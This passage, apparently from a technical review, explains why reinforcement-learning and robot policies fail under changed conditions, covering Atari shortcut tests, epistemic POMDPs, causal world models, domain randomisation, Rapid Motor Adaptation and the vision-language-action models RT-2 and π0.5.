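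Object-centric agents receive information about the objects on the screen instead of the raw picture. One such agent scored 80 in Boxing after its character changed colour, whereas PPO using pixels scored −1. In Pong with the lazy enemy, the same type of agent scored 12, compared with −15 for PPO. SCoBots, which make decisions with small decision trees over object properties, had the smallest overall loss, at 20%, and lost less than 30% in 9 of the 15 games. Object information helped most when only the appearance changed, and most changes to gameplay still caused large losses.

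### Acting without knowing which environment one is in

An agent that hasn't learned a misleading shortcut may still have seen too few environments to know how a new one works. Ghosh, Rahme and colleagues (2021) argue in *Why Generalization in RL is Difficult* that such an agent should act differently from one that knows how the new environment works.

One example from the literature is a robot zookeeper that has to find the otters. It can look through the windows of the enclosures, which works 95% of the time in any zoo, or read a hand-drawn map. In the training zoos the robot can learn to read every map perfectly, so standard training favours the map. In a new zoo it may misread the map more than 5% of the time, and looking through the windows would then be the better choice.

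Formally, the training data D leave many environments M possible, each with probability P(M | D). The goal is to find the policy π that maximises the average of J_M(π), its expected reward in environment M, weighted by these probabilities. The agent may see its surroundings perfectly and still not know which M it is in. Ghosh and colleagues call this problem an epistemic POMDP. A POMDP (partially observable Markov decision process) is the standard model of decisions in which part of the situation is hidden. Here the hidden part is what the agent has not learned about its environment.

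#### Two possible mazes

In a small version of an example from the paper, a robot faces three forks in a row. In maze A the exit lies after left, left, left, and in maze B after right, right, right. Any other route takes the robot back to the start. After training, the two mazes are equally likely, and they look identical to the robot. Leaving the maze earns a reward of 1, which shrinks by 1% for each fork passed.

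| Policy | Average attempts to get out | Expected reward |
|---|---|---|
| Always go left | 1 in maze A, never in maze B | 0.49 |
| Choose at random at every fork | 8 | 0.80 |
| Choose at random once, then stay on that side | 2 | 0.94 |
| Try left, and if that fails try right | 1.5 | 0.96 |

A policy that always goes left works perfectly in maze A but never solves maze B. The best policy remembers that the left route failed. A robot without memory should choose at random only at the first fork, because by the second it can see which side it is on. With ten forks, choosing at random at every fork earns about 0.01, compared with 0.83 for choosing at random only at the first.

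The size of the penalty for a mistake also matters. Ghosh and colleagues show that a policy can be optimal in 99% of the possible environments and still do worse on average than random choice. This happens if the penalty for its mistake in the remaining 1% is more than 99 times the reward for a correct action.

#### Evidence for the argument

Ghosh and colleagues trained a DQN agent to name the item of clothing in a picture. It could keep guessing until it was right but lost a point for each wrong guess. On new pictures, the agent either answered correctly on the first guess or kept repeating the same wrong answer. An agent that worked through the labels from most to least likely did better on the new pictures, although both performed equally well on the training pictures.

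For more complex games, the researchers proposed LEEP, an algorithm that trains four policies on overlapping subsets of the training levels. It penalises each policy for differing from the combined policy, which can still take any action that at least one of the four favours. After training on 200 levels, LEEP scored higher than PPO on new levels in three of four games and about the same in the fourth. In a maze game with only 50 training levels, PPO's performance on new levels fell during training until it was worse than the untrained policy's. LEEP avoided this decline. An ensemble without the penalty gave a smaller improvement, so having several policies explains only part of the gain.

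The argument applies only when different possible environments call for different behaviour. If one policy is best in all of them, invariance is enough. Otherwise the best policy generally uses what has happened so far in the attempt. This partly conflicts with the driving results, in which access to history made imitation worse. A policy therefore needs both a memory and training that rewards using it to detect failure, not merely to copy the previous action.

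### What these agents have learned

The Atari scores reported by Blüml and colleagues are more uneven than we would expect if the agents had memorised their games and learned nothing general. The researchers come close to that stronger conclusion when they write that agents "often completely overfit to their training tasks".

In Breakout, turning the paddle and ball red cut DQN's score from 123 to 4. When all the blocks were turned red instead, DQN scored 144 and PPO's score rose from 391 to 413. When the flying enemies in Star Gunner stood still, DQN's score rose from 59,269 to 235,031 and IMPALA's from 166,881 to 878,106. The CoinRun agents still avoided obstacles on newly generated levels, which an agent that had only memorised sequences of button presses could not have done.

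A large drop also does not prove that the agent used a misleading cue. If the paddle changes colour, the network may no longer recognise it. The object-centric agents' resistance to colour changes fits this explanation. The lazy enemy is better evidence of a shortcut because it breaks one correlation without changing how any object looks. Even this variation creates combinations of ball and paddle positions that were rare or absent in training, so an unfamiliar picture may explain part of the drop.

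Agents trained in one environment can learn skills that survive some changes, but a high training score does not indicate which ones. C51, DQN and IMPALA all scored similarly well in the original Freeway, but when the cars stopped, C51 and DQN scored zero while IMPALA improved slightly.

### From Atari to robots

The size of these drops probably does not carry over to robots. Kirk and colleagues point out that the standard Atari tests evaluate agents in exactly the environment they trained in, so the usual procedure does nothing to discourage agents from relying on that environment's quirks. Pong's opponent, for example, follows the same rule in every game. A real kitchen has few regularities that exact, because people put things down in slightly different places and the light changes. Blüml and colleagues also acknowledge that results from these stylised games may not transfer to more realistic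 settings.

This failure can occur outside Atari and reinforcement learning, whenever a policy relies on a cue that accompanies the right action throughout training and then stops doing so. Robot data contain many possible cues, such as a fixed camera, a table that is always in the same place, or an operator who always starts with the cups. A small set of demonstrations contains more of these coincidences than a large and varied one. Language instructions do not remove the problem, because a VLA can learn to ignore them if the scene alone predicts what the demonstrator did.

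Finding such a cue in a robot is also harder. HackAtari can freeze one paddle by overwriting one number in memory, and a computer can then play thousands of games. With a real table-clearing robot, moving the bin also changes the shadows, the arm's path and the distance to other objects. If the robot then fails, engineers need further trials to tell whether it had been relying on the bin's old position or could not reach the new one.

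## What varied training can and cannot supply

If the people who record the table-clearing demonstrations move the bin between recordings, the rule "carry rubbish to the left end of the table" no longer fits the data. Varied training removes such shortcuts, but only those that depend on something that varies. In *Robust Agents Learn Causal World Models*, Richens and Everitt (2024) proved that an agent which keeps making nearly the best decisions under a large enough set of changes must have learned an approximate causal model of its environment. A causal model describes which things influence which, and how strongly, so an agent can use it to predict the effect of altering one of them from outside.

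The theorem measures performance by regret, which is the expected reward of the best possible policy minus that of the agent's policy. If the best policy would clear 90% of tables in a changed kitchen and the robot clears 85%, its regret is 5 percentage points. The changes in the theorem are interventions, meaning that something outside the system sets or alters a variable, regardless of its usual causes. Examples include keeping a lamp at full brightness and moving every mug 20 centimetres to the left.

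### Two explanations of the same data

Suppose the dishwasher has a warning light, and its door is sometimes locked. The robot sees the light and decides whether to load the dishwasher or stack the plates beside the sink. It earns 1 for loading when the door is unlocked or for stacking when it is locked, and 0 otherwise. This is an invented log of 100 evenings:

| | Door locked | Door unlocked |
|---|---|---|
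| Light on | 24 | 6 |
| Light off | 6 | 64 |

Two kinds of wiring fit this log. In one, the light's circuit powers the lock, so the light causes the locking. The light is on 30% of the time, and the door is locked in 80% of cases when it is on and 9% when it is off. In the other, the lock switches on the light. The door is locked 30% of the time, and the light is on in 80% of cases when the door is locked and 9% when it is not. Both wirings produce the same frequencies for the four combinations of light and lock, so ten thousand more evenings of data would not show which is right. The best policy is also the same under both, which is to stack the plates if the light is on and load them otherwise.

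Now a technician forces the light on permanently.

| Actual wiring | Chance the door is locked | Reward for stacking | Reward for loading |
|---|---|---|---|
| Light causes lock | 80% | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| Lock causes light | 30% | 0.3 | 0.7 |

A robot that keeps stacking has a regret of 0 under the first wiring and 0.4 under the second. A robot that switches to loading has a regret of 0.6 under the first and 0 under the second. To do well in either case, the policy has to reflect the actual wiring, which the log does not record. As with the brake light, someone would have to switch the light on by hand to find out which wiring the robot has.

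The proof shows how to work out the causal model from the agent's choices. Under the first wiring, the technician could force the light on every evening but also unlock the door by hand on a random share of evenings, 1 − q. The door is then locked with probability 0.8q, so a robot that knows q should start stacking once 0.8q exceeds 0.5, that is, once q exceeds 0.625. An observer who sees only the value of q at which the robot changes its choice can calculate 0.5/0.625 = 0.8, the strength of the link from light to lock. Richens and Everitt extended this procedure to all the variables that influence the reward, including ones the agent cannot observe. "Learned a causal model" therefore means that the agent's policies under many changes contain the same information as a causal model, whether or not the network has a separate part that looks like one.

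The result also covers agents that are slightly worse than optimal. If the agent's regret is at most δ, errors in the recovered probabilities grow in proportion to δ when δ is small, and the recovered model may lack some weak causal links. Conversely, an approximate causal model is enough to calculate a policy with low regret.

### Limits of the theorem

The theorem assumes that the agent knows what has changed. Richens and Everitt give the example of a doctor who moves to a ward where the patients have already received a treatment. The doctor knows about the treatment but has to work out its effects on diseases and symptoms without experimenting. This assumption does not weaken the claim that robust agents need a causal model, because an agent that copes with unannounced changes could cope with announced ones by ignoring the announcement. It matters more for the converse claim, that an agent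 with a causal model will be robust. A robot with a perfect model of the light and the lock can work out what to do if it knows that a technician has forced the light on, but it still has to discover that this has happened.

The theorem also assumes that the agent's decision does not affect the environment. Choosing where to take the plates does not change the lock, but most of a robot's actions change what it faces next. The set of changes is also idealised, because it contains every way of setting or remapping each variable without regard to the others, and every random mixture of these. Nobody tests robots on anything like this. A robot that copes with fifty kinds of lighting may have learned nothing about friction. Richens and Everitt expect agents that are robust to fewer changes to have learned part of the causal model, but they did not prove it.

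The best decision must also depend on the state of the environment. If one behaviour is best throughout, the agent needs no causal model.

Ceriscioli and Mohan (2025), in *Agents Robust to Distribution Shifts Learn Causal World Models Even Under Mediation*, dropped the assumption that an agent's decisions do not affect its environment. An earlier workshop version, *Causal Discovery via Adaptive Agents in Multi-Agent and Sequential Decision Tasks*, uses the example of an AI-controlled sprinkler. The agent receives a reward when the grass is wet and a penalty for using water. It observes the month, which affects the chance of rain. Turning on the sprinkler wets the grass, so the agent's decision changes a variable that determines its reward. The workshop version's algorithm recovers the causal structure from the agent's best policies under many interventions, but it requires the reward function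 and the immediate effects of the agent's actions as inputs, and it still needs the best policy for every mixture of interventions.

*Planning under Distribution Shifts with Causal POMDPs* (Ceriscioli and Mohan, 2026) addresses changes that the agent is not told about. The agent keeps a joint set of probabilities over the current state of the world and what has changed, and updates them after each observation. Suppose, as an invented example, that dry plates slip in 5% of grasps and wet ones in 50%, and that the robot initially puts the chance that the plates are wet at 10%. One slip raises this probability to 53%, and a second raises it to 92%. Ceriscioli and Mohan prove that planning with these combined beliefs keeps the mathematical form that standard planning algorithms rely on. The result is theoretical, and they warn that two different changes can sometimes produce identical observations,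 in which case the agent cannot tell them apart however long it observes.

### Varying the conditions or knowing the physics

Chapman, Karhadkar and Montúfar (2025), in *Zero-Shot Context Generalization in Reinforcement Learning from Few Training Contexts*, describe generalising from a few training environments as impossible without further structure or prior knowledge. Engineers who have equations for the physics can supply that knowledge directly. Chapman and colleagues train in a single environment, but for each recorded step they use a straight-line approximation to calculate where the robot would have ended up if, say, the friction had been slightly different. They also train on these calculated steps. The approximation's error grows with the square of the change, so doubling the difference in friction roughly quadruples the error. In simulated control tasks, policies trained this way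 generalised about as well as policies trained in many environments.

Nobody has usable equations for everything in a kitchen, so it is more common to vary the training conditions. In domain randomisation, the simulator draws properties such as friction, mass and lighting at random from set ranges for each rollout. These draws are interventions in the sense used above, because the simulator sets the friction independently of everything else in the scene. A policy can learn invariance, meaning one behaviour that works across the whole range. If it has a memory, it can also learn in-context adaptation, in which it infers the current conditions from recent events and changes its behaviour while the network's weights stay fixed.

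### How many environments are enough

In *Leveraging Procedural Generation to Benchmark Reinforcement Learning*, Cobbe, Hesse and colleagues (2019) measured how much variety an agent needs in training before it can handle new levels. Their Procgen benchmark has 16 simple video games, including CoinRun, each with a practically unlimited supply of computer-generated levels. The researchers used PPO to train each agent for 200 million steps on a set of between 100 and 100,000 levels, then tested it on levels it had never seen.

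In almost every game, agents trained on small sets of levels did much better on those levels than on new ones. Closing this gap took as many as 10,000 levels. In many games, adding training levels beyond a certain point also raised scores on the training levels. Cobbe and colleagues attribute this to the mix of difficulties in a large set, which works like a series of graded exercises.

In another experiment, agents played the levels in a fixed order and had to finish each one to reach the next, much as in the standard Atari games. The agents became competent at the first several levels but rarely got past the twentieth. When the researchers shuffled the order, the agents' scores showed that they had learned almost nothing about the game in general. Larger networks learned faster and did better on new levels, while the smallest design, which researchers often use for Atari, barely learned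 at all.

The figure of 10,000 applies to these games, and the test levels came from the same generator as the training levels. Training on many levels does not prepare an agent for changes that the generator never makes. The CoinRun agents that ran past the displaced coin had trained on varied levels, but the coin's position had not varied.

### A robot hand and a widening simulator

Engineers who use domain randomisation have to decide how wide to make each range. If the ranges are too narrow, the real robot may fall outside them, and if they are too wide, the policy may never learn the task. In 2019, OpenAI automated this choice while training a human-like robot hand to solve a Rubik's cube, and called the method automatic domain randomisation (Akkaya, Andrychowicz and colleagues, *Solving Rubik's Cube with a Robot Hand*).

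Training starts in a single simulated environment based on measurements of the real hand. As the policy improves, the algorithm widens the ranges from which it draws simulated properties such as friction. Suppose the friction range runs from 0.9 to 1.1. The algorithm sometimes fixes friction at 1.1, draws every other property at random from its own range, and records how well the policy does. Once it has enough of these results, it averages them. It raises the upper limit, say to 1.12, if the average is above one threshold, and reduces it, say to 1.08, if the average is below a second, lower threshold. It adjusts both ends of every range this way. Policies trained on wide ranges from the start learned more slowly, and the wider the ranges, the slower they learned.

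The researchers first tested the method on a simpler task, turning a block in the hand to a series of target orientations. An attempt ended when the hand dropped the block, ran out of time or reached 50 targets. The table gives the average number of targets reached, over 500 simulated and 10 real attempts per policy.

| Ranges used in training | Simulation | Real hand |
|---|---|---|
| Set by engineers, 14 days of training | 42.5 | 2.7 |
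| Automatic, 14 days of training | 40.5 | 13.3 |
| Automatic, longer training at larger scale | 46.7 | 32.0 |

The two policies with equal training time did about equally well in simulation, so simulated performance did not predict the large difference on the real hand. But ranges set by engineers can work. An earlier policy trained with such ranges averaged 18.8 targets on the real hand, but only 4.0 when the team reran it after altering the hardware. This drop suggests that the engineers had tuned its training to one particular set-up.

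For the Rubik's cube, ordinary software worked out the sequence of moves and the network carried them out. The best policy trained for months on roughly 13,000 years of simulated experience. It completed half of a full scramble in 6 of 10 attempts and all of it in 2 of 10. Two successes in 10 is consistent with a true success rate anywhere from about 6% to 51%. These attempts used a cube with built-in sensors that reported how far each face had turned. With cameras alone, the hand completed half the scramble twice and never finished.

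#### Gloves, tied fingers and broken joints

Akkaya and colleagues also disturbed the hand in ways it had not met in training. They put a rubber glove on it, tied some of its fingers together, covered it with a blanket, and poked the cube with a pen and a toy giraffe. The hand still managed several moves under each condition, but the researchers did not measure how much worse it did. The simulator had also applied disturbances from random neural networks to stand in for unmodelled physical effects, and this may have helped the hand cope with the poking.

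The better evidence for adaptation comes from 10,000 simulated attempts by a policy with a memory that carried information from one moment to the next. The policy took about 5.6 seconds to turn the whole cube over the first time and about 4 seconds later on, although its weights never changed. When the researchers erased the memory partway through, the policy slowed down and then sped up again. When they abruptly changed the simulated physics, it slowed down and also failed more often for a while, probably because it was still acting on what it had inferred about the old conditions.

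Disabling a random joint caused a sharp rise in failures, which then gradually declined. But the policy never did as well as it had with a working hand, or quite as well as in runs where the joint had been broken from the start. One possible reason is that its memory already held a description of the hand that was hard to revise.

The researchers then trained a separate small network to predict physical properties from the policy's memory. At the start of an attempt, the network did no better than chance at telling whether the cube was larger or smaller than average. After the policy had handled the cube for a few seconds, the network was right more than 80% of the time. It was right about the cube's mass only 50–60% of the time, perhaps because mass has less effect on how the hand turns a Rubik's cube.

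### Rapid Motor Adaptation

The Rubik's cube policy learned to infer its conditions, though no one designed it to. Kumar, Fu and colleagues (2021), in *RMA*, built this inference into a walking controller for a 12-kilogram four-legged robot with no camera. Their method, Rapid Motor Adaptation, has two training stages, both in simulation.

In the first stage, the controller has access to facts that a real robot cannot measure. The simulator describes the physical conditions with a vector e of 17 numbers: three for the mass of the load and its position, twelve for the strength of the motors, one for friction and one for the height of the ground. A small network μ compresses these into a code of eight numbers, z = μ(e). The policy π then chooses target positions for the robot's 12 joints from its current state x, its previous action and the code:

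a_t = π(x_t, a_(t−1), z_t)

Reinforcement learning trains μ and π together, so the code contains whatever information helps the robot walk. Two physical conditions that require the same movements can have the same code.

The second stage removes the need for the hidden facts. How far a joint's actual movement differs from the command depends on the load, the motors and the ground, so another network, φ, learns to estimate the code from the last 50 states and actions, which cover half a second. The simulator knows the correct code, so φ can be trained by ordinary supervised learning to minimise ‖φ(recent motion) − z‖². During training, the robot walks using φ's own estimates, which are random at first, and the resulting motion is labelled with the correct codes. This is the idea behind DAgger, with the simulator as the expert. If the robot walked using the correct codes instead, φ would train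 only on examples of good walking.

On the real robot, π runs 100 times a second and φ about 10 times a second. Neither network changes any further.

#### Results in simulation and on oil

In the simulated tests, the conditions changed about once a second on average and ranged slightly more widely than in training.

| Controller | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Receives the correct code | 76.2% |
| Estimates the code from recent motion (Rapid Motor Adaptation) | 73.5% |
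| Ordinary domain randomisation, with no code | 62.4% |
| Estimates the 17 physical values instead of the code | 56.5% |
| Rapid Motor Adaptation with the estimation switched off | 52.1% |

The difference between 73.5% and 62.4% roughly measures what adaptation adds to invariance here, because the policy without a code has to find one way of walking that suits all conditions. Kumar and colleagues describe such policies as too cautious. A robot that cannot tell ice from carpet has to walk on carpet as if it might be ice. Switching off the estimation in a policy trained with a code gave a lower score than training without one, probably because the policy had learned to depend on the code. A method that searched for a good code by trial and error in the test environment succeeded only 41.7% of the time, because the conditions kept changing before it could find one.

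The researchers poured oil on a plastic sheet and wrapped the real robot's feet in plastic, and it crossed the sheet in 90% of attempts. In one recorded crossing, the estimated code shifted when the robot began to slip, and the robot recovered its stride. The code stayed at its new value because the surface was still slippery. The robot also carried 12 kilograms, twice the largest load in its training. With the estimation switched off, it rarely fell but stopped moving forward when the load exceeded 8 kilograms.

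The simulator had no stairs, sinking ground or vegetation, but the robot walked on sand, mud and tall grass without failing and got down a set of stairs on a hiking trail in 70% of attempts. Most of the indoor tests used only five attempts each, so the percentages are approximate. Some failures occurred after a sudden drop on the stairs or when rocks blocked several legs at once. Because the robot relies on an estimate based on its last half-second of motion, it cannot anticipate a step it has not reached yet.

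### Walking robots in 2025 and 2026

Domain randomisation is now routine in robot locomotion. *RPL* (2026), on humanoid robots that walk over difficult ground, lists typical ranges. Friction runs from 0.5 to 1.25, the body's mass varies from 1 kilogram below normal to 3 above, and commands arrive up to 20 milliseconds late. The depth cameras shift by up to 2.5 centimetres and rotate by up to 3 degrees, and 5% of their pixels drop out. The company Figure combines the method with a foundation model. According to its *Introducing Helix 02*, a vision-language-action system chooses the humanoid's movements, and a lower-level controller carries them out and keeps the robot balanced. That controller trained in more than 200,000 parallel simulated environments. A foundation-model agent of this kind therefore gets part of its robustness from randomised simulation.

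*VLK* (2026) shows that the effect of varied training depends heavily on which properties vary. The researchers trained a humanoid's visual walking policy in four ways and tested each version in simulation while both the lighting and the camera changed.

| What varied in training | Walking success |
|---|---|
| Neither | 41% |
| Camera only | 48% |
| Lighting only | 87% |
| Both | 90% |

Nearly all the benefit came from varying the lighting. This may reflect how strongly the test altered the lighting and the camera, so camera changes are not necessarily harmless.

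Other recent work varies the robot itself. *LocoFormer* (2025) trained one policy on a large set of generated bodies with two or four legs, some with wheels, and then ran it on real robots it had not trained on. The policy's memory is several orders of magnitude longer than the few hundred milliseconds typical of earlier controllers. It includes previous attempts, so the policy can use what happened the last time it fell. *H-Zero* (2025) trained a policy on many humanoids, with more modest results. On unfamiliar robots, the policy walked moderately well but tended to jitter and drift until brief fine-tuning on the particular robot made it steadier.

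Researchers now also train robots to cope with broken parts. In *Learning Fault-Tolerant Locomotion with Adaptive Gait Timing*, Gravina, Rossini and colleagues (2026) simulated motors losing power and let the policy adjust the rhythm of the robot's steps. They tested the policy on a real 68-kilogram quadruped, though only on flat ground. The policy in *Mixture-of-Experts RL for Fault-Tolerant Legged Locomotion* (2026) was exposed to failures as severe as the loss of both hind legs, which leaves the robot able only to drag its body along. In *Rapid Embodiment Adaptation for Quadrupedal Locomotion* (2026), researchers restricted the joints of one front leg while the robot was walking, and the robot switched to a lopsided gait that kept it balanced.

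The more varied the training, the more a policy needs to work out its current conditions. *Meta-Reinforcement Learning with Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning* (2026) trained humanoid controllers under varying wind and gravity as well as the usual friction and mass. Controllers that could not infer the current physics sometimes acted as though they were in another of their training environments. Controllers that used recent experience moved much like a policy trained on a single set of conditions.

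This inference also takes time. *TAM* (2026) adds a module that corrects the motor forces of a robot arm. After an abrupt change in the simulated physics, the arm took 4.6 seconds to return to its usual accuracy, or 1.7 seconds with extra training. Both times are longer than the roughly 0.4 seconds a glass takes to fall from a table 75 centimetres high. Once the arm had recovered, its joints were off by less than 2 degrees, compared with about 14 degrees without the module.

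### Changes that nobody randomised

These results show that a policy for a single task can be robust if its training conditions were varied enough. The walking robot could only walk, and the hand could only turn a cube, yet both coped with changes that a policy trained in one fixed simulation probably could not have handled. Comparing a foundation-model agent with a policy trained in one room therefore does not show how the agent compares with a single-task policy trained in widely randomised conditions.

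Robustness can extend somewhat beyond the properties randomised in training. Nobody simulated oil or rubber gloves, but both act largely through friction, which the simulators did vary. *Dynamics Are Learned, Not Told* (2026) criticises methods in the style of Rapid Motor Adaptation for relying on a fixed list of physical parameters, because real changes can combine several factors, vary over time or involve effects that no simulator models. It proposes representing a change by its effects on the robot's movement instead. The success on sand and mud suggests that a compressed code already does some of this, but only when the new effects resemble ones from training.

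Even a small physical change can fall outside the range of conditions covered in training. *SHOES* (2026) starts with a four-legged robot that learned to walk barefoot in 4,096 parallel simulations. Putting shoes on the robot changes the contact between its feet and the ground, and the researchers expected this to make the original policy perform worse. They keep that policy fixed and train an addition to it with the shoes on.

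Training ranges also have to cover every property at once. Suppose that 20 independent properties affect the table-clearing robot, and that each has a 95% chance of falling within its training range in a new home. The chance that all 20 do is 0.95^20, or about 36%, so training that seems thorough can still leave most homes with at least one property outside its range. A value outside its range does not always cause a failure.

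Some changes require behavior that a policy cannot learn just from training on a wider range of physical conditions. If the dishwasher door jams, a policy trained with many door weights and hinge frictions may pull harder or adjust its grip. It will not have learned to stack the plates beside the sink unless some training environments included a door that would not open and a reward for dealing with the plates in another way. The same applies to an instruction to leave the glasses. An engineer can add either case to the simulator, but only by anticipating it.

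## How robot foundation models use broad data

Developers of a robot foundation model start with a model that has already learned from images and text on the web, then train it on recordings from many robots, rooms and tasks. If the web data include pictures of safety goggles, the robot can recognise a pair on the worktop even if its developers did not anticipate them. It must also know how to pick them up, so the benefit depends on how the model connects what it learned from the web to movement.

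### The parts of a vision-language-action model

Most vision-language-action models (VLAs) have two main parts. The backbone is a pretrained vision-language model that splits the camera images and the instruction into tokens, which are small pieces such as patches of an image or parts of words. For each token, it computes a set of numbers that reflects the token's context. The other part turns these numbers into motor commands.

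The simplest way to make a vision-language model control a robot is to treat actions as text. *RT-2* (Brohan, Brown and colleagues, 2023), an early vision-language-action model (VLA), divides the range of each movement, rotation and gripper setting into 256 bins and outputs each action as a string of eight numbers. This needs no new components, but it is slow. The largest version of RT-2 issued only one to three actions per second.

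Many later VLAs instead have an action expert, a smaller network that takes the backbone's output and produces a chunk of actions at once. The expert in π0.5, a VLA from the company Physical Intelligence, produces 50 actions at a time, enough for one second of movement.

### Flow matching

Action experts often use flow matching, which turns random noise into a plausible action in small steps. This avoids averaging the actions of demonstrators who do the same task differently. Suppose a glass stands between the gripper and the bin, and half the demonstrators go round it on the left (−1) and half on the right (+1). A network trained to minimise the average squared error would output 0, sending the gripper into the glass and knocking it over.

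During training, the computer takes a recorded action a and some random noise ω and blends them:

a_τ = τa + (1 − τ)ω

Here τ runs from 0 (pure noise) to 1 (the recorded action). If the action a is 1, the noise ω is 0.2 and τ is 0.5, the blend is 0.6. The network receives the blend, τ and the backbone's output, and learns to predict a − ω, the direction from the noise to the action, which is 0.8 in this example.

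When the robot is in use, there is no recorded action, so the expert starts from fresh noise and repeatedly moves a short way in the direction it predicts. π0.5 takes ten such steps. At first the predicted direction is close to an average of both routes round the glass. But a value that starts slightly to the right stays there, which makes the right-hand route more probable, so later steps push it further right. In this symmetrical example, noise below 0 ends near −1 and noise above 0 ends near +1. The real expert refines all 50 actions together, so the gripper does not change sides halfway.

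Flow matching lets a policy represent several good ways of doing a task, but it does not by itself help the robot in conditions the demonstrations never covered.

### What each part could contribute

The backbone should help most with changes in what the robot sees or is told. For example, it may help the robot recognise an unfamiliar mug or match "the thing for draining pasta" to a colander.

Robots have to learn movements from robot data, though it can come from other robots. For example, a wheeled robot can learn to lift plates by the edge using data from a fixed arm with a similar gripper. Both kinds of data mainly support invariance, because they let familiar behaviour work in more places. They help less with adaptation, because most vision-language-action models (VLAs) still use only current observations.

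### RT-2 and RT-1

RT-2 provided early evidence that web knowledge could improve a robot's actions. Brohan and colleagues at Google DeepMind compared it with RT-1, a much smaller policy without vision-language pretraining. Both learned from the same demonstrations, which 13 robots had collected over 17 months in an office kitchen. These demonstrations covered many tasks, so RT-1 was also a multi-task policy, and the comparison tests the value of web pretraining rather than of training on many tasks.

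RT-2 has two versions, one built on the vision-language model PaLI-X (55 billion parameters) and one on PaLM-E (12 billion). The table gives success rates on a real robot.

| Test | RT-1 | RT-2 (PaLI-X) | RT-2 (PaLM-E) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks from training | 92% | 91% | 93% |
| Unfamiliar objects, easy | 31% | 70% | 84% |
| Unfamiliar objects, hard | 43% | 62% | 76% |
| Unfamiliar backgrounds, easy | 71% | 96% | 75% |
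| Unfamiliar backgrounds, hard | 9% | 48% | 71% |
| Unfamiliar environments, easy | 26% | 63% | 36% |
| Unfamiliar environments, hard | 14% | 35% | 33% |
| Average of the six changed tests | 32% | 62% | 62% |

The three models did equally well on familiar tasks. After the changes, RT-1's success rate fell by about 60 percentage points, and those of both RT-2 versions fell by about 30. The individual rows are less certain than the averages because the researchers ran each instruction only one to five times. PaLM-E's pretraining had included robot images from planning tasks, which may have resembled some of the test scenes.

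RT-2 also did better than RT-1 on instructions that required knowledge missing from the robot data, such as "move banana near the sum of two plus one". Its two versions averaged 60% and 40% on tests of symbols, simple reasoning and recognising people, compared with 17% for RT-1.

The PaLI-X version has more than 1,500 times as many parameters as RT-1, so its size might explain the difference. To test this, the researchers trained a 5-billion-parameter version from scratch on the robot data. It averaged 9% in the changed conditions, while the same network averaged 42% when it started from its pretrained weights. A large network was therefore not enough on its own, at least with this amount of robot data. Two other policies with pretrained vision components but no vision-language model averaged 10% and 12%, though they also did worse than RT-1 on the familiar tasks.

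Web training did not teach RT-2 any new movements. It could push a can onto a picture of a heart, which no demonstration had shown, but it was poor at wiping with a towel or grasping an object by its handle. It also had trouble with unfamiliar physics. In a separate set-up, a smaller version that had learned to push blocks around a table was asked to push a pen. It went to the right object, but the pen rolled off the table.

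### What went into π0.5

In *π0.5*, Black, Brown and colleagues (2025) tried to get a robot to work in homes it had never been in. Their model controls a wheeled robot with two arms, and they trained it on data from six sources.

| Source | Contents |
|---|---|
| The same kinds of robot in homes | About 400 hours of household tasks in about 100 homes |
| Fixed robots in other homes | One or two arms attached to a surface, which are easier to transport |
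| Laboratory robots | Many robot types and tasks, from folding shirts to grinding coffee beans |
| Step labels | Recordings marked with the current step, such as "pick up the pillow" |
| Web data | Image captions, questions about images, and the locations of objects |
| Verbal instructions | People telling a robot which step to do next as it carries out a task |

In the first stage of training, 97.6% of the examples came from sources other than wheeled robots doing household tasks. At that stage the model produced all its outputs, including actions, as tokens. The second stage added the action expert and focused on homes, dropping the laboratory data but keeping the web data.

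#### Choosing a step, then moving

π0.5 makes each decision at two levels. Given the observation o and the overall instruction ℓ, it first writes a short step ℓ′, such as "pick up the plate". It then produces an action chunk A for that step:

π(A, ℓ′ | o, ℓ) = π(A | o, ℓ′) · π(ℓ′ | o, ℓ)

The same network chooses each step and carries it out, whereas *Hi Robot* uses separate models for the two levels. The second level, which carries out the step, does not use the overall instruction. A person may ask for a clean kitchen in a room the robot has never seen, but once the model has chosen "pick up the plate", it can draw on every recording of a robot picking up a plate.

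This arrangement also allows some adaptation. If a plate slips back onto the worktop, the new images may lead the model to choose "pick up the plate" again. But π0.5 has little memory, and Black and colleagues report that it sometimes opened and closed a drawer several times while putting things away.

The researchers tested the choice of steps separately by keeping the lower level fixed and changing what selected the steps. π0.5's own choices gave the best results, even better than a human expert's. GPT-4, which had no training on robot data, gave the worst. GPT-4 is far behind current models, so a newer one might do much better. Removing the step choice but keeping the step labels in training gave the second-best result. Much of the benefit therefore came from learning about steps in training rather than from writing them out each time.

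#### Homes absent from training

Black and colleagues tested π0.5 in three real homes that were not in its training data. The robots had to put dishes in a sink, items in a drawer and laundry in a basket, with ten attempts per task. Many tasks took two to five minutes. The scores measured the share of steps completed. The robots made consistent progress in all three homes, but unfamiliar drawer handles and stiff cabinets remained a problem in some places.

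For more controlled comparisons, the researchers built mock kitchens and bedrooms, also absent from the training data. They trained versions of the model on data from 3, 12, 22, 53, 82 and 104 locations, keeping the number of distinct examples the same so that versions with more locations did not also have more data. Performance generally improved with the number of locations. The 104-location version performed similarly to a control model trained on data from the test rooms.

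That result depended on the earlier training on other robots, step labels and web data. Without it, a model did significantly worse, even when it had trained in the test rooms. On full cleaning tasks, removing either the fixed-robot data or the laboratory data significantly reduced performance, while removing the web data made no statistically significant difference.

### Which data helped with unfamiliar objects

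A separate test measured whether the robot followed specific instructions. The robot had to find one of five objects on a worktop and put it in a drawer or sink. The target was further away than the others, so a robot that ignored the instruction would choose correctly about 20% of the time. The figures below come from *π0.5* (2025), Physical Intelligence's announcement of the model. "Chose" is the share of attempts in which the robot went for the right object, and "placed" is the share in which it also put the object in the right place.

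| Training data | Familiar kinds: chose | Familiar kinds: placed | Unfamiliar kinds: chose | Unfamiliar kinds: placed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everything | 86% | 83% | 94% | 94% |
| No web data | 86% | 82% | 80% | 74% |
| No laboratory data from other robots | 74% | 67% | 67% | 49% |
| No fixed robots in other homes | 66% | 57% | 33% | 31% |

Removing the web data had almost no effect with familiar kinds of object, but it lowered the placement rate for unfamiliar kinds by 20 points, probably because the web data had taught the model what these objects were called and looked like.

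The data from fixed robots mattered most. Without them, the robot chose the right unfamiliar object in 33% of attempts, not far above chance. The data covered both other robots and other homes, so the test cannot separate the value of different robot bodies from that of different rooms and household items. They may also have taught the model to use the instruction instead of guessing the target from the scene.

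The laboratory data also seem to have helped with movement. When the robot chose the right unfamiliar object, it placed it correctly about 73% of the time if trained without laboratory data, 93% without web data, and 100% with all the data.

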